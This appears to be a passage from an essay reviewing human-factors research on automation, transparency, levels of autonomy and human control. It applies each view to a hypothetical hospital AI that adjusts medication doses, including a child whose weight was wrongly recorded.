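By Norman's reasoning, the hospital could leave the AI in charge of doses but have it mention anything a good colleague would. It might tell the pharmacist that this dose is more than double the child's last one, or that it has raised another patient's dose three times in a week without any effect. But if it mentions too much, people may ignore it, as they ignored most of the robot's questions in the office game.

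Norman would answer that a sufficiently intelligent machine can judge what is worth mentioning. Such a machine was hard to imagine building in 1990. Today's language models can easily produce such commentary, but Endsley's warning that fluent language hides unreliability applies to it too.

### High automation with high human control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that people need not lose control as machines gain it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and says that designers should aim for high levels of both. It criticises Sheridan and Verplank's influential ten-level scale, which runs from full human control to full computer autonomy, for making this combination hard to imagine. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer chooses the picture and can change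 the settings.

In the hospital, the AI could check every order against the patient's whole medical record, while doctors and pharmacists decided what it was allowed to do with the results. For instance, they might let it adjust adults' doses by up to 10% but require a pharmacist's approval to change any child's dose. They could also preview and undo its changes.

But control and automation do sometimes compete. When a pharmacist and the AI disagree about a dose that a patient needs now, only one of them can make the final decision. Having a lot of control doesn't guarantee awareness either, because people can set sensible limits and, months later, pay no attention to what the AI does within them. Shneiderman's framework still seems better for design than a scale on which people can gain control only if the machine does less, but researchers have to test separately whether people with more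 control know what is happening.

### Experiments on transparency

Transparency means showing people what the machine is doing, why, and how near it is to its limits. Wickens describes the hope behind it as a "free lunch". If people lose awareness because they no longer make the decisions, the remedy is to give some decisions back, which also gives up some of the benefit of automation. But if the cause is that they can't see what the machine is doing, a better display could help them when the machine fails without making it less useful the rest of the time.

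Wickens reports two experiments that are relevant here. In the first, people steered a simplified simulation of a NASA robotic arm in one of three ways: by hand, by hand with an orange line showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. On the seventh it led the arm into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. The autopilot gave the best results of the three while the guidance was correct and the worst when it was wrong. Steering by hand with the line gave better results than steering without it while the line was correct, and the line did little harm when it was wrong. This result favours less autonomy, since people who steered with the line got some of the benefit of automation with much less of the risk.

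The second was Trapsilawati's air traffic experiment, in which a side view of the aircraft's altitudes prevented much of the drop in performance when the aid first gave a wrong recommendation. The side view also improved performance slightly when the advice was correct.

However, the display improved situation awareness more when the aid was perfectly reliable than when it was right in only five trials out of six. It improved performance less with the perfectly reliable aid, so better awareness may not be what helped people at the first failure. A bigger limitation, which Wickens acknowledges, is that the experiment never tested a failure of an aid that only analysed the situation. It therefore can't show whether transparency makes a highly automated system as safe to take over from as a less automated one.

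Endsley cites two large reviews that found transparency improved people's awareness and reduced the out-of-the-loop problem. She is less hopeful about explanations of how an AI works, since people often have no time to read them. Even with explanations, people may form very inaccurate ideas about an AI and be slow to give them up.

This would favour a simple display in the pharmacy. The order could show the weight the AI used beside a small graph of the child's earlier weights, where a sudden jump from 20 to 44 kilograms would be hard to miss. A paragraph explaining how the AI calculated the dose would probably help less, because the calculation was correct.

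The life-support experiment suggests that transparency has limits, since most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had already opened the readings that contradicted it. Supporters of transparency can reply that the students had to combine several readings themselves, whereas a good display does that for them. But a designer can do this only for problems somebody has anticipated. For example, a graph of weights won't help if the nurse picked the wrong patient from a list.

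### Autonomy as two things instead of one

Everyone so far has more or less agreed on what it means to give AI more or less autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues think the word covers two different things. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Problems arise when they don't match:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
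|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | People trust the machine too much | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | People carry most of the burden | People rely on the machine too little |

They give NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of relying on a machine too little. The rovers could have done more by themselves, but failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely.

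The distinction is useful for the hospital because one system can be in several of these positions at once. The AI may be excellent at spotting dangerous drug combinations but have no power to hold an order, and poor at spotting wrong weights but free to change doses. The hospital should then decide on autonomy for each task rather than for the AI as a whole, giving it more freedom with the first task and less with the second.

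For similar reasons, Bradshaw and colleagues reject scales of autonomy. A machine does several things at once, and it isn't always clear which counts as more autonomous. In a 2012 report they welcomed, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the American military, recommended that the Department of Defense abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy. They think designers should spend less effort on dividing up tasks and more on helping people and machines understand, predict and direct each other.

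They also cite David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, which holds that organisations use any improvement to get more work done, or get it done faster. If the AI saves each pharmacist two hours a day, the hospital may give them more wards instead of more time to think about unusual orders. Restraint, transparency and extra control all depend on people having some attention to spare, which managers may already have used up by assigning more work.

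Bradshaw and colleagues also wrote that full autonomy was "barely possible" and that even the brightest machines would remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future. Driverless taxis and agents that finish a day's programming make these claims look too pessimistic. They could reply that they meant no machine or person can cope with every task and situation, and that a taxi which works only in certain cities is no exception. That reading makes the claim easier to defend but less useful, because a hospital only needs an AI that can handle medication orders, not one that can do everything.

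### Should designers keep the levels?

David Kaber defended levels of automation in a 2018 position paper, to which Jamieson and Skraaning replied. By their account, he accepted that experiments on the levels had given inconsistent results and that too many of them used artificial tasks. But he thought the levels were useful and the best thing researchers had to offer designers. He wanted more detailed models and more realistic studies, and warned against discarding what was good in the approach along with its faults. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the approach was already 65 years old.

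They pointed to people who had tried to use levels and given up. According to an FAA working group, several airlines began by defining a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots, but dropped it because pilots switch on the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust in different combinations, which don't form a single order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anybody found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. One workshop isn't much evidence, but the airlines had used the levels in their daily work.

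Jamieson and Skraaning also think the levels distract designers from other questions. When they helped plan a highly automated nuclear plant, they had to decide whether the crew should deal with many separate automated agents or a single one that coordinated the rest. They also had to decide whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels.

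Critics of the levels can be faulted for offering no replacement, but they replied that researchers shouldn't keep using predictions that fail just because they lack better ones. In Xu and colleagues' summary, Kaber argued that some of the criticism was misplaced because people had confused automation with autonomy, and the older scales were never meant for agents that set their own objectives and choose how to reach them.

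Levels of autonomy remain popular. Mohsin and colleagues match five levels of AI autonomy to tasks in security operations, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* applies the idea to AI agents. This shows that people find levels convenient for describing systems and writing rules about them, but not that a system's level predicts how well its users will cope when it fails, which is what Jamieson and Skraaning doubted. A hospital could reasonably use levels to describe its systems and write rules about them without relying on them to make that prediction.

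For the medication AI, Kaber's approach would mean defining several levels for each part of the job and comparing them in tests with working pharmacists. Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to learn from prototypes in realistic simulators. They would probably want to know early on whether the AI should raise a doubtful dose with the doctor who ordered it, the pharmacist, the nurse or all three. In the case of the child's weight, who the AI alerts could matter more than its level, because the nurse at the bedside can see immediately that the child doesn't weigh 44 kilograms.

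### People as more than a component

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the whole field that studies these problems has always treated people as unreliable machine parts. Training, procedures, design and automation are all meant to make human work less variable. But real work never quite matches what designers imagined, and people adjust to fill the gap. Trying to remove that variability can therefore make things worse, which is the irony of their title.

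One of their examples comes from a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthesia teams who had received a new computerised monitor for heart operations. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to go through an elaborate set-up before every operation, plugging in sensors, labelling channels and arranging the display. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the monitor showed it only after this set-up. Anybody who looked only at the finished display would have thought the new monitor worked well by itself.

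Hollnagel and Dekker also reject what they call the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can replace one part of a job without changing the rest. A pharmacist whose official task is to check doses may also know that the scales in one clinic show pounds, and may call the ward when something looks odd. If the hospital automates only the official task, it may lose the check that would have caught the error in the child's weight, and nobody would discover that loss by measuring the AI's accuracy.

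They would advise finding out how pharmacists actually work before deciding what the AI should do. They suggest asking staff about obstacles and about "the stupidest thing we're asking you to do" to make a system work. This costs little compared with a trial, and it might reveal problems like the scales that show pounds.

However, variability can also kill patients, such as when tired pharmacists misread labels or different doctors choose different doses for no good reason. Hollnagel and Dekker's view is also difficult to test, because they could credit human adjustment whenever a system works and blame the designers whenever it doesn't. They want to keep variability "within acceptable limits" rather than let everyone improvise, but they don't explain how to tell a useful adjustment from a dangerous one beforehand.

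A hospital could make some progress by letting pharmacists overrule the AI's dose limits if they record a reason, and then reading the reasons. If several pharmacists overruled the limits for patients from the same clinic, someone could check the clinic's scales.
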